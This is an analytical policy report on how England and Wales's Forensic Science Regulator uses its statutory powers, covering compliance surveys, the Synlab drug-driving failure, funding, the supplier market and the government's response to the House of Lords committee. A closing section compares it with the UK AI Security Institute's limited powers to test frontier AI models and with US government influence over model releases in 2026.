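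Compliance for work on phones, computers and other digital devices rose from 19% to 33%. An interim survey of digital units, covering the year to July 2024, gives a fairer comparison. Compliance in recovering data with an off-the-shelf tool, the task Pugh had used as his measure in 2023, rose from 19% to 37%. That looks like real progress, particularly as the interim survey reached more of the units outside the main digital departments, and those units tended to be weaker. Results for other tasks were mixed. Compliance in analysing a device's location records, for instance, fell from 35% to 22%, and Pugh attributed such falls to the wider coverage.

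The regulator's compliance figures also fell because they now included the newly visible units. In 2023, 83% of respondents doing digital device work said they had validated their methods, but in 2025 only 58% did. In the interim survey, Pugh's staff looked at the main digital departments separately and found that just over 90% still reported competent practitioners, close to the original level.

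Jayne Meir, the deputy chief constable who leads on digital forensics for the police chiefs, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that accreditation sometimes causes difficulties for digital units because new phones, computers and techniques keep arriving.

Compliance in specialist video work rose from 2% to 19%, but the change in scoring exaggerates the improvement. The share of organisations reporting compliance rose from 8% to 18% on one task that both the 2023 and interim surveys covered, recovering footage from a recorder removed from its CCTV system. The share of units reporting that they had competent practitioners also rose, from 20% in 2023 to 68% in 2025, and the share reporting validated methods rose from 10% to 27%.

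Almost all of this progress was in recovering and processing footage. No organisation held accreditation for the specialist analysis that follows, such as comparing faces or estimating a person's height. No image comparison expert had held it in 2020 either. In the interim survey, 23 organisations doing specialist video work had not yet compared their practices with the requirements, which is the first step.

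Customers put little pressure on suppliers to comply. The Forensic Science Regulator asked digital units whether the outside suppliers they used had passed the units' own suitability checks, and 23% of respondents said no. Some of these suppliers may have offered rare specialist services, but plenty of accredited companies were available for ordinary work on digital devices.

UKAS separately measures compliance, but only among the organisations it accredits. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee in December 2025 that 67% complied with the Code, compared with 68% in 2020. The statutory Code did not exist in 2020, so the earlier figure must refer to the non-statutory codes. The number of accredited organisations rose from 71 to 92 over the same period, which implies that the number complying rose from about 48 to about 62. But a third of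 accredited forensic organisations still did not comply with the Code two years after it took effect.

### Referrals and formal notices

Forensic units and others made 183 referrals to the Regulator in the year to July 2025, up from 139 the year before and 115 the year before that. More than three-quarters came from the organisation with the problem. In 2022–23 most had come from companies, but by 2024–25 most came from law enforcement. This is a good sign, because police units had been slower than companies to adopt the standards.

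The office could not keep up with referrals. By the end of the year it had closed only 34 of the 183 new ones. Including older referrals, 245 were open, 40 of them from before July 2022, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's figures. The office closed about half of new referrals within the year in 2022–23, about a third in 2023–24 and about a fifth in 2024–25. Staff check each referral for urgent risks when it arrives, so those still open have not necessarily been neglected. But a backlog of this size makes it harder to know which laboratories are endangering criminal cases.

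Pugh did not use his formal powers in the year to July 2024. In the following year he issued five section 5 notices to four parties. He issued two to give units legal cover for sharing case files, and the other three after informal requests had failed, in some cases because the unit had stopped responding. All the investigations were still open in July 2025.

By then the power to issue compliance notices had existed for almost 22 months, and Pugh had not issued one. Marc Bailey, who succeeded him that month, inherited several investigations, including the largest, which concerned estimates of vehicle speed.

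### Estimating speed from video

Police and commercial experts often use footage from traffic or dashboard cameras to work out a car's speed before a collision. In the simplest version, the analyst measures how far the car moved between two frames and divides by the time between them. Suppose the car covers 15 metres in 25 frames. If the camera recorded 25 frames a second, the car was doing about 34 mph. If it recorded 20 a second, the car was doing about 27 mph, which is within a 30 mph limit. The analyst must also choose the pixels that mark the car's position and may pass the footage through several software packages, and each step adds uncertainty.

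Pugh received the poor proficiency test results in October 2023. Testers sometimes make these tests deliberately difficult, so the results did not prove that courts had been given wrong speeds. But no organisation was accredited for the work, so he had no independent assurance about anyone's casework.

Pugh set out to identify everyone doing the work, reminded them of the Code's requirements and asked those who continued the work to assess themselves against it. By April 2024 he had found 37 police organisations and 11 companies. Fifteen of the police organisations had suspended the work, and all 11 companies were still doing it. He later told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the 15 had stopped immediately when he wrote to them about the risks.

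This is the best example of the new system changing what forensic units did, but it is hard to say how much the legal powers contributed. Pugh's letters told forces about a specific danger, and a responsible chief officer might have stopped the work after reading the same letter from a regulator without powers. The companies had the same legal incentive as the police and continued the work. They may have been more confident in their methods or reluctant to give up the income.

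When Pugh warned the courts in August 2024, his main concerns were unvalidated methods, unclear margins of error and weak checking by colleagues. The Forensic Science Regulator (2024) had still not determined whether the organisations that had continued working, or had resumed after a suspension, posed a substantial risk in real cases.

Practice improved while Pugh investigated. Some organisations bought better software, trained their staff or reviewed past cases, and a national police network for collision investigation supplied standard procedures and began larger validation studies. By July 2025 Pugh was satisfied that one group of organisations was managing the risk well enough to continue under monitoring. A second group had stopped doing the work, but some of its members were passing it to organisations that still did it, and none of those was accredited either. A third group had still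 not reassured him.

### Whether the powers are under-used

On a favourable reading of the record, the threat of enforcement is enough. Pugh's staff mention the investigation powers when they ask for information, and organisations generally cooperate. If a unit stops risky work or fixes its method, the Regulator has no ground for a notice, so a successful threat leads to no formal action. Low compliance is also consistent with an absence of notices, because a lack of accreditation alone is not enough for one.

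The other reading is that the Regulator uses his powers too little. The third group of speed estimators had still not satisfied him 21 months after the first warning, and he had neither cleared them nor ordered them to do anything. Police forces that see widespread non-compliance and no notices could also conclude that enforcement is unlikely. The Westminster Commission blamed weak enforcement of the accreditation timetable on fear of disrupting investigations. That fear explains only part of the lack of notices, because a notice can let a unit keep working while ordering it to validate its method by a certain date.

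The main obstacle seems to have been the earlier step of deciding who posed a substantial risk. Pugh had to collect and assess technical evidence from 48 organisations while referrals accumulated. A regulator with more staff might have decided sooner, and might have issued notices in some of those cases.

On the evidence to July 2025, the threat of enforcement worked best when Pugh wrote to a named leader about a specific fault. It was much less effective at getting units through accreditation, which is slow and expensive. For example, 23 video organisations had not started. The first compliance notice against a police force would test the powers better than more letters, because it would show other forces what the Regulator was prepared to do.

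### Training police to collect CCTV

Front-line police collect very large amounts of CCTV footage, and their forces can follow the National Police Chiefs' Council's framework instead of seeking accreditation. In the 2023 survey, forces estimated their own compliance with the framework at anywhere from zero to 90%, and some did not know. Many had not understood how the framework applied to them.

A basic College of Policing course became available around July 2023, shortly before the Code took effect. The Forensic Science Regulator reported that more than 71,000 police staff had completed it by July 2024 and almost 115,000 by July 2025. Nobody knew how many people needed the training, so the police chiefs' council compared the totals with the number of staff registered on the College's learning platform. On this measure, 17 forces had trained more than 31% of their staff by July 2024. Nine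 others had such low figures that the council and the Regulator reminded forces that the framework was a regulatory requirement. Take-up had improved considerably a year later.

The legal requirement probably helped, since it gave the national police lead for CCTV something firmer than advice to point to. But the course was new, so numbers would have risen somewhat anyway, and there is no count from before the Code for comparison. The task was also far easier than accreditation, because a force could make progress by getting staff through a standard course, without validating methods or paying for an outside assessment.

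It is less clear that officers now recover footage better. Completing a course does not show that someone can do the job under pressure, and the survey is weak evidence of improvement. Indicative compliance for CCTV recovery rose from 22% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, but the 2023 figure excluded the framework, and the Regulator could not fully account for the framework in 2025. The same problem may have distorted the result for simple audio work, where forces can also use the framework. Compliance there fell from 9% to 2%, probably because many forces chose the framework over accreditation.

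### The accredited drug-driving laboratory

Synlab Laboratory Services, part of a group that mainly did medical testing, did the analysis in the rescinded drug-driving prosecutions. The fullest account is the Forensic Science Regulator's *Lessons learnt review* (2024). In early 2019 there was a shortage of capacity for drug-driving analysis after the failures at Randox and Key Forensic Services. A group of police forces identified Synlab as a possible supplier and asked Key, by then under new ownership, to take the main contract and subcontract work to Synlab. When Synlab began work on real cases in April 2019, it had been accredited for the full range of tests for about four months and had never done this kind of analysis for the criminal courts.

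An early warning came in June 2019, when UKAS found that the laboratory was not fully carrying out its procedures for duplicate tests and quality control samples. Synlab suspended its own accreditation for the affected work, and UKAS restored it in August. Key had persistent doubts and sent Synlab samples containing known drugs without identifying them as tests. The results raised a concern that Synlab attributed to one member of staff. Key also hired a consultant, who judged the methods valid in theory. UKAS's next assessment, in July 2020, was remote because of the pandemic and did not cover the drug-driving work.

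In November 2020 an expert working for a defendant found problems in a batch of results. Key stopped sending samples to Synlab the following month. During 2021 UKAS recommended restoring Synlab's accreditation if it completed certain actions, and the police group managing the response was optimistic that it would. In March 2022 an independent scientist Pugh had commissioned reported major weaknesses in the test method and quality control. In December 2022, two years after Key stopped sending samples, Pugh concluded that none of Synlab's drug-driving results were reliable, apart from a few that another laboratory could confirm.

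Synlab had analysed 4,255 samples and reported 1,778 as over the legal limit. The authorities rescinded those 1,778 results. Key retested 97 samples that were still usable and confirmed that 15 were over the limit. The other 82 had probably degraded, so the original results were not necessarily wrong. Another 2,181 samples had come back clear or under the limit. If the method also gave results that were too low, some drivers who should have been prosecuted may not have been, though nobody has established how many. Unlike in the Randox case, none of the reviews raised concerns that staff had manipulated data.

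Pugh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that Synlab had been, on the face of it, "compliant with the code and fully accredited". But Synlab tested its last samples nearly three years before the statutory Code took effect, so it can only have complied with the non-statutory codes. Its accreditation was also suspended for about two months of its first year. In January 2023 UKAS withdrew the accreditation retroactively for the whole period, which did little to help anyone who had relied on it when the results went to court.

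The case is therefore better evidence about accreditation than about the statutory system. The Forensic Science Regulator argued that the new powers, with proper scientific scrutiny and a well-designed compliance notice, could have reduced or removed the risk. This is plausible, since the suspension in June 2019 would have been an obvious moment to investigate. But UKAS told the Regulator's office about a suspension without flagging any need for regulatory action, so the powers would have helped only if somebody had recognised what the suspension meant.

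The changes since then mostly address that weakness. Pugh wanted UKAS to notify the Regulator formally of every suspension, and UKAS now reviews a laboratory three months after restoring a suspended accreditation. Pugh also set out to create regular proficiency tests for drug-driving laboratories. Version 2 of the Code prescribes more of the analysis itself, although the Regulator normally leaves laboratories to choose and validate their own methods.

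Key had a smaller failure in its drug-driving work after the Code took effect. For three months in 2024, the company used the same batch of reference material both to calibrate its instrument and to check the calibration, so a fault in the material could have gone undetected. Key reported the mistake to the Regulator in October 2024. An independent scientific review found that it had not invalidated any results, and the Regulator decided that Key had complied with version 1 of the Code, which, unlike version 2, did not directly address the point.

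Key found and reported its own error within weeks, an encouraging contrast with Synlab. The Act may not explain the difference, because Key was a more experienced laboratory with a simpler problem, and forensic units were already reporting their own mistakes before the Act. The surveys also cannot show whether another laboratory has failings like Synlab's. Drug-driving analysis scored above 90% for compliance in 2023 and 100% in 2025, but a laboratory with Synlab's paperwork would have counted as compliant in both years.

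### Whether the law changed behaviour

No survey of compliance predates the Act. The pilot came 18 months after the Act became law, and by the 2023 survey organisations knew when the Code would take effect. Some had presumably started to prepare, so the 2023 figures include part of any effect the law had. There is also no comparison group of similar English and Welsh units that were not subject to the Code.

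A few rougher measures cover both the non-statutory codes and the statutory Code. On Gillian Tully's figures, the number of organisations that had shown they followed the non-statutory codes grew by about eight a year between 2014 and 2020. In March 2023, 52 organisations qualified to transfer to the statutory Code. By October, 45 had done so, and UKAS removed the old codes from the accreditation of the other seven. UKAS's percentage works out to about 62 organisations accredited to the Code by December 2025. That is again an increase of about eight a year, or fewer new organisations if some of the seven came back.

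On this count, the law did not speed up accreditation. It may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed or stopped without the Code. The organisations that found compliance easiest had probably gained accreditation first, and a separate legal duty had pushed many fingerprint bureaux to do so before 2020. Because the figures count organisations, a large police force gaining accreditation for most of its digital work also counts the same as a small firm gaining it for one test.

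Referrals numbered 133 in 2019–20, 115 in the first statutory year and 183 in 2024–25. The later rise could reflect the legal duty to report, better detection or more mistakes, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

The people closest to the change think the law mattered. Pugh told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the Code had changed the outlook of all providers: "If they had not taken notice before, they started to." The Forensic Science Regulator reported that many digital organisations had not increased their efforts until the requirement became statutory. Pugh had an interest in the success of a system he had built, but his account fits what police participants in Amoako and McCartney's study predicted before the Act.

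Police forces were getting more practical help over the same years. Chief Constable Paul Gibson, the police chiefs' lead on forensics, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the Forensic Capability Network helps forces meet the Code and gain accreditation, so that 43 forces do not each have to do the same work. The network began in 2020 and took its current form in 2023, the year the Code came into force. Some of the improvement in digital work may be due as much to this support as to the law, though the law probably gave forces a stronger reason to use the help.

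The law probably made forensic units and their leaders more attentive, and it gave the Regulator his first reasonable picture of who was doing what. The evidence that it raised compliance is weaker, and is best for digital work. There is almost no evidence on whether forensic results have become more reliable, because nobody has measured error rates across the field before and after the change.

Sexual assault referral centres may provide a better test. Pugh surveyed them in February and March 2025, before the Code applied to their medical examinations, and 45 of 52 units replied. Compliance was between 30% and 42%, about 18% had validated their methods and none had gained accreditation. The October 2025 start date had by then been public for two years. Pugh kept to it, expecting most centres to declare that they did not comply. A repeat survey could compare the same centres before and after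 the Code applied to them, provided the Regulator's staff use the same questions and scoring.

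## The regulator's budget, its independence and the market it oversees

The Forensic Science Regulator exercises its powers with a very small staff and budget. In 2024–25 the office had nine full-time-equivalent staff besides the Regulator and a budget of £944,875, according to Gary Pugh's last annual report. That budget was less than 0.2% of the roughly £550 million that police forces in England and Wales spend on forensic science each year.

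### Staff and money

Pay took up £725,038 of the budget, which left £219,837 for everything else. By December 2025 Marc Bailey, Pugh's successor, had a team of 14. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that his funding had risen by about 20%, apparently since 2023–24, when the budget was under £800,000. If so, it rose to at most about £960,000.

Bailey credited the new staff with making the office's first inspection possible. He wanted more money to inspect more effectively and to recruit the experts needed to bring the remaining activities under the Code. A larger team might also reduce the backlog of open referrals, but it would not solve the funding problems that kept case review outside the Code.

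Investigations have no set budget. When Bailey gave evidence, he was negotiating with the Home Office to fund an unusual step needed to complete one. He would not describe the step in public, and he said there was no structured way to ask for such funding. The lack of assured funding limits what the Regulator can do with the power to demand information. The Regulator can make a laboratory hand over its raw data but may then need outside scientists to interpret it, as Pugh did in the Synlab case.

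The office's information systems have also slowed its work. The Home Office paid for the online platform that collected the 2025 compliance survey, but it had limited functions when it was delivered. According to the annual report, this caused delays and put extra pressure on staff. Parliament did not receive the report for the year to July 2025, with its compliance figures, until July 2026.

### Ties to the Home Office

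Under the Act, the Home Secretary consults the Regulator and then provides whatever staff and facilities the Home Secretary considers necessary. Pugh said he could find no process in the Home Office for doing this. The department employs the Regulator's staff, but the Regulator directs them. The department also funds the police, so if the Regulator demands expensive improvements from police laboratories, the cost falls on budgets that the department itself funds.

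In January 2026, Christophe Prince, the Home Office's data and identity director, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the department, as the Regulator's sponsor, would keep talking to the Regulator "on behalf of policing" about reducing costs and burdens. It is awkward for a regulator to hear the case for lighter rules from the department that decides its budget. Officials can reasonably pass on complaints, though, and Pugh agreed with the police that the old crime scene rules were ineffective.

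There is no evidence that ministers have used the budget to influence an investigation. The Regulator has some protection, because the Home Secretary must lay the annual report before Parliament but does not approve it. Pugh used his reports to draw attention to the exemption for government bodies, several of which belong to the Home Office.

A framework agreement should set out the Regulator's relationship with the Home Office more clearly. Pugh discovered while in office that, as a statutory office-holder, he should have had one with the department's most senior official. He and the Home Office drafted it from a government template. The draft establishes the Regulator's office as separate from the Home Office and covers how the Regulator secures resources. It was with the Treasury when Pugh left in July 2025, and in December Bailey was still waiting for it. Pugh promised publication "in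 due course" in a foreword he wrote as he stepped down, which appeared in the annual report released in July 2026.

The agreement also gives the Regulator a line of communication to the Justice Secretary, which Pugh said "took some persuading". He had the firm impression that the Ministry of Justice saw forensic science as the Home Office's problem. A stronger link would make sense, because the courts need reliable evidence whichever side it helps, while the Home Office has a particular interest in successful prosecutions.

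The Regulator also faces pressure from a wider government drive to cut the administrative cost of regulation by 25% during this Parliament. Nobody has a reliable baseline for that cost in forensic science. Bailey's office does not collect figures on compliance costs, and he was struggling to find robust evidence for the complaints he heard, partly because people defined "burden" in so many ways. He had begun working with police chiefs to gather evidence.

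The target could distort decisions even if the Regulator agrees with its aim. The Home Office can estimate how much a relaxed rule saves the police, as it did for crime scenes, but nobody can say how much relaxing the rule reduces reliability. The savings will therefore tend to look more certain than the risks.

### Who pays for accreditation

Forensic units pay for their own assessments. Matt Gantley of UKAS told the peers that the smallest provider it accredits needs about five days of assessment and pays around £6,000 a year. Providers most commonly need about 15 days and pay around £20,000. UKAS charges everyone the same rate and does not subsidise small firms. Gantley said it raises fees only in line with inflation.

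The sharpest criticism of this system came from the Westminster Commission on Forensic Science, which reported in June 2025 after a two-and-a-half-year investigation. Angela Gallop, a prominent forensic scientist, and Baroness Sue Black chaired it. According to evidence given to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, the parliamentary group on miscarriages of justice set it up after the government failed to deliver a promised royal commission on criminal justice. The Westminster Commission described accreditation as "over-engineered", said it stifled disciplines and destabilised the market, and called for an immediate halt to the growth of in-house police forensics.

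Gantley replied that the assessments had to be rigorous and that the fees were not extortionate. He said that if a provider had built a bureaucratic quality system, that was the provider's choice. Pugh partly agreed, saying he had seen organisations treat accreditation as a badge and create management systems that were far too complex.

This is only a partial answer to the complaint. The police did not choose the repetitive assessments of their crime scene sites, for example. Besides the fee, a unit has to pay for validation, competence tests and paperwork before an assessor arrives. Even the lowest fee is a lot for a sole trader. At the £72 an hour that legal aid paid a drugs expert in Gillian Tully's time as Regulator, earning £6,000 would take about 83 hours of paid work.

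Baroness Young, a former regulator of health and social care, suspected that UKAS was expensive because it had a monopoly and little reason to cut its costs. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, agreed to look at the experience of other departments that use UKAS. Comparing its fees with those charged abroad would help test Young's suspicion, because a non-profit body can still be inefficient.

It is unclear how many firms have left the market because of these costs. Lord Drayson told Pugh and Bailey that the committee had heard of many practitioners who could not meet the requirements on the money they received. Pugh replied that the standards had been coming for nearly 20 years, and that anyone who wanted to do forensic science should secure the resources to do it properly. That is a fair reply to a police force or a large company, which can plan its budget, but it is harder on a defence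 expert whose fees are set by legal aid.

UKAS and the Regulator are now developing milestones towards compliance with the Code and then accreditation, with free training and self-assessment tools. These should make preparation cheaper, but providers will still pay for the assessment itself.

### Capture and the dominant supplier

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the businesses it regulates. Drayson raised the possibility after Bailey said the largest companies were very happy with the quality system. Demanding rules can suit a large company if they drive out smaller rivals. Bailey replied that he took no instructions from any one company, consulted as widely as possible and knew of no sign of capture. He added that commercial providers supplied only about a quarter of forensic services, so he did not think they could dominate.

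His answer deals with whether companies influence the rules, but the peers also worried that the Regulator might be unable to discipline a company the police could not do without. The committee heard estimates that Eurofins Forensic Services now has between 80% and 86% of the external market. There were three major suppliers at the time of the committee's 2019 inquiry. Eurofins has since absorbed one, Cellmark, and Baroness Walmsley said another, Key Forensic Services, had been facing administration.

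Young argued that the Regulator could not press Eurofins very hard, because the police had no alternative supplier. She thought it could not press police forces very hard either, because it could hardly forbid them to do forensic work. Prince disagreed, pointing to the police forces that had responded to the Regulator over speed estimates from video. But dozens of organisations did that work, so investigators could turn to another when one stopped, whereas few laboratories could take over if Eurofins had to stop DNA profiling.

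Some of the Regulator's powers remain useful despite this dependence, because a compliance notice need not ban any work. But a public notice against a company with so many cases could lead to challenges across the courts, which any Regulator would have to consider. Pugh had issued no compliance notices to anyone by July 2025, so we cannot tell from his record whether he would have treated Eurofins differently.

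A large buyer may have more influence over Eurofins than the Regulator has. Jones said the Metropolitan Police's contract requires the company to innovate and to pass a proportion of the work to smaller firms. She reported the force's view that it and Eurofins needed each other equally. Most forces are much smaller and have less bargaining power.

Drayson asked what the Home Office would do if Eurofins raised its prices or changed its business. Jones described the planned reforms but no contingency plan. Amanda-Jane Balfour, who became the department's first director of forensic services in September 2025, said she would develop a market strategy with the police and suppliers. She had no date for completing it.

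### Problems outside the Regulator's powers

The 2021 Act gave the Regulator no say over what the police pay for forensic work, which tests they order or whether a supplier stays in business. The Lords committee had wanted the Regulator to oversee the market as well, as part of what Baroness Warwick called "root-and-branch reform" (Parallel Parliament, *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System (S&T Committee Report) Debate*, 2021).

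Bailey told the peers he had not looked into taking on the wider role, but would commission a report on the necessary powers if the government wanted him to. Young said that in her experience a regulator had to watch the market, because a care provider with 800 residents could not maintain quality once it had gone bust. Pugh thought someone first had to decide what the forensic market was for. He noted that police forces both provided and bought forensic services, and that a chief constable could open a laboratory without anyone scrutinising the investment.

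The government does not know exactly how forensic work is divided between the police and private companies, and Jones said this lack of information had shocked her more than anything else as a new minister. Home Office witnesses put spending on private suppliers at about £78 million to £90 million of the £550 million total, which would leave around 85% of spending with the police. Pugh disputed that the police did most of the work, pointing out that private companies alone carried out 19 of the 36 activities under the Code, while the police alone carried out seven. Both descriptions can be true, because his count gives a rare specialist test the same weight as the examination of phones.

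Quality rules cannot sustain specialist skills. Police now order too few examinations of fibres and footprints for companies to make money from them. Gallop told the committee that textile fibres had been essential to solving the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager killed in London in 1993. The Regulator can require a fibre examiner to use a valid method, but cannot make the police send the examiner any work.

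Legal aid pays defence experts less than prosecutors pay for equivalent work, and Walmsley said the committee had heard that the rate was about half. The Home Office considers itself responsible for ensuring that suppliers exist, but leaves the Ministry of Justice to fund the defence's use of them. Pugh tried to have defence work included in the government's forensic reform programme but failed because it was not a policing matter.

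### The Lords report and the government's response

The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* on 17 February 2026. It found that the commercial market had become dysfunctional and that oversight of in-house police work was poor. Police had a backlog of more than 20,000 digital devices, and lost or badly stored exhibits were putting prosecutions and appeals at risk. In its press release, *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, the committee warned that the Regulator "may be unwilling to impose sanctions on a near-monopoly provider".

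That warning is a judgement about incentives, since the committee had no example of the Regulator sparing Eurofins. Jones had pointed out that police may seize ten devices and urgently need only one, so some devices in the backlog may not be delaying a case.

The committee wanted the government to create a National Institute for Forensic Science within the year. The institute would assess the country's forensic capacity, preserve skills that companies cannot profitably maintain, and organise training and research. The peers also wanted ministers in both departments to take explicit responsibility for forensic science, and police forces to publish standard data on their laboratories and any quality failures. These proposals would do more to address the missing information and the loss of skills than further enforcement powers could.

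Shortly before the report appeared, the government announced plans for a national forensic service within a new National Police Service. The peers welcomed a national service but wanted a "sterile corridor" between its scientists and police investigators, like the one in Scotland. They feared that police control could unconsciously bias which tests scientists ran and how they interpreted the results.

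Ministers replied on 21 April 2026 in the UK Government's *Government response to Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026). The barrister James Miller explained in *Rebuilding Forensic Science for Criminal Justice* (2026) that the nine-page response supported the national service but was less supportive of the corridor. Ministers relied instead on the Regulator to keep issuing and enforcing compliance notices. Miller found the response lacklustre and wrote that it largely ignored the institute's proposed interim role, although the police reforms will not take full effect until 2034.

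Jones had already told the committee that forensic science could be independent without leaving the police. She cited Finland, where it remains part of policing, and the Code's requirement for impartiality. She acknowledged that it was too early to know whether the Regulator would provide everything the government needed. Gallop wrote to Jones that the plan was "a major misstep" and would cause more miscarriages of justice, according to The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* (2026). Gallop would prefer the Home Office to set prices and divide the work among accredited suppliers.

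Jones is right that a police laboratory can produce impartial results, and the Regulator can check whether the scientists there use valid methods. The Regulator would find it much harder to notice when investigators never requested a test, and some of the bias could come from those omissions. A single national service would also be even harder to suspend than Eurofins, and the Regulator's staff would be employed by the department that created the service.

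## What AI safety institutes can see and what they cannot demand

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives about 70 times the Forensic Science Regulator's annual budget but has weaker powers. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, answer a question or postpone a release. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the consequences in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). AISI may not get a new model before release, companies may not disclose incidents, and no action is required when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

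The American institute, now called CAISI, also relies on voluntary agreements and has far less money. The White House nevertheless dealt directly with the companies in 2026 and influenced who could use several new models.

### The law in late 2026

Britain has no legislation designed for the most capable AI models, although other laws already bind some developers. The Commons committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including that public bodies have no statutory powers to obtain a model for testing or to halt its release, and that developers have no general duty to report incidents or to let anyone independent verify their safety claims.

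The committee also found that the UK has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. This may matter as much as the missing powers, because an inspector with full access to a model would still need a standard to judge it against, just as the forensic Regulator needed the Code before investigating anyone.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, pose a separate difficulty. AISI can test such a model without the developer's permission once it is public, but by then nobody can recall the copies. The committee noted that Chinese companies are releasing more of these models.

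Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made a historical argument for enforcement in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The government created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" on AI. He described AISI's work as understanding how advanced systems behave and helping to shape technical standards, a more limited role than an inspectorate's.

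### What testing has found

AISI finds real faults when developers cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a government annual report that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the tests are useful, but the total alone doesn't show how serious the faults were, or how many the developers fixed or would have found without help.

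AISI also measures what models can do, which helps the government prepare even when there is no fault to fix. In May 2026 it published results on how long a cyber task the best models could reliably complete. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

Some of AISI's influence does not depend on early access to the most advanced models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe early access as the centre of how AISI operates, and it failed in September 2026.

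### The interrupted tests of September 2026

A pre-release test requires the developer's agreement. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model that month. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access.

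On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

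A senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies". The administration wanted to secure American systems before other countries received the models. This concern is reasonable for a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and that few people can use yet. It is less persuasive for models the companies had already launched, unless the aim was to protect versions with fewer safeguards or other material that only testers receive.

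The administration changed its mind after 17 days. American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of a Telegraph report. But AISI still had no right to any model. Companies could refuse to share theirs, and the White House could repeat its request.

On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government. If these included the models launched on 22 September, the results could still help the developers fix faults but would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

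The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced these tests but did not name the models, state how long the tests lasted, or explain whether AISI could publish the results if a developer objected. It also gave no details of what the developers had supplied.

What a tester can learn depends heavily on the type of access. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. A tester who has only the finished product learns that the refusal works against the attempts made in the test. With the safeguards off, the tester can find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. Internal documents might show whether the developer had already seen the same problem and what it did about it. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with some safeguards off in July.

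If AISI concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, the law does not require the developer to wait. AISI can try to persuade the company or warn ministers, who can publicly pressure the company. In the October announcement, Narayan urged companies that could not adequately control the risks, "do not release the system". The forensic Regulators made similar appeals to police forces before 2021. Those appeals worked on people who already wanted to improve, and companies that let AISI test their models may well be more receptive than the average police force was. But an AI company may have billions of dollars and its lead over a competitor at stake in a release, which gives it a strong reason to interpret doubtful results in its own favour.

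### American control over releases

The US government has used much stronger pressure than its institute's voluntary agreements suggest. In June 2026 the government caused two of the most capable American models to become unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

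By July the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC. According to its report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves, giving their strongest cybersecurity models to selected partners through Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

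Both accounts could be true, since a company that wants to keep the government's goodwill may treat a request much like an order. The difference between a request and an order matters if the company thinks the government is wrong. The forensic Regulator must give reasons for a compliance notice, and the laboratory can appeal to a tribunal. An informal request doesn't automatically come with reasons or a right of appeal, and outsiders may learn of it only from the press.

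The White House has also sought voluntary promises, and in October it published a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with some leading companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards an industry standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing the most advanced AI unanswered.

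These events add a problem for AISI that the forensic Regulator never had, because no foreign government was telling police laboratories what to withhold. Even if Parliament gave AISI a right to obtain models, the US government might ask an American developer not to hand one over.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some private evaluators now see more of a developer's work than they would by testing its models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

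According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants the public to be able to hold it accountable for its decisions, but publishing some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine that evidence in private and publish their conclusions about the risks. Anthropic wants them to be expert and independent, so they cannot hold shares in the company they evaluate.

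*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto, but it had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said its aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster.

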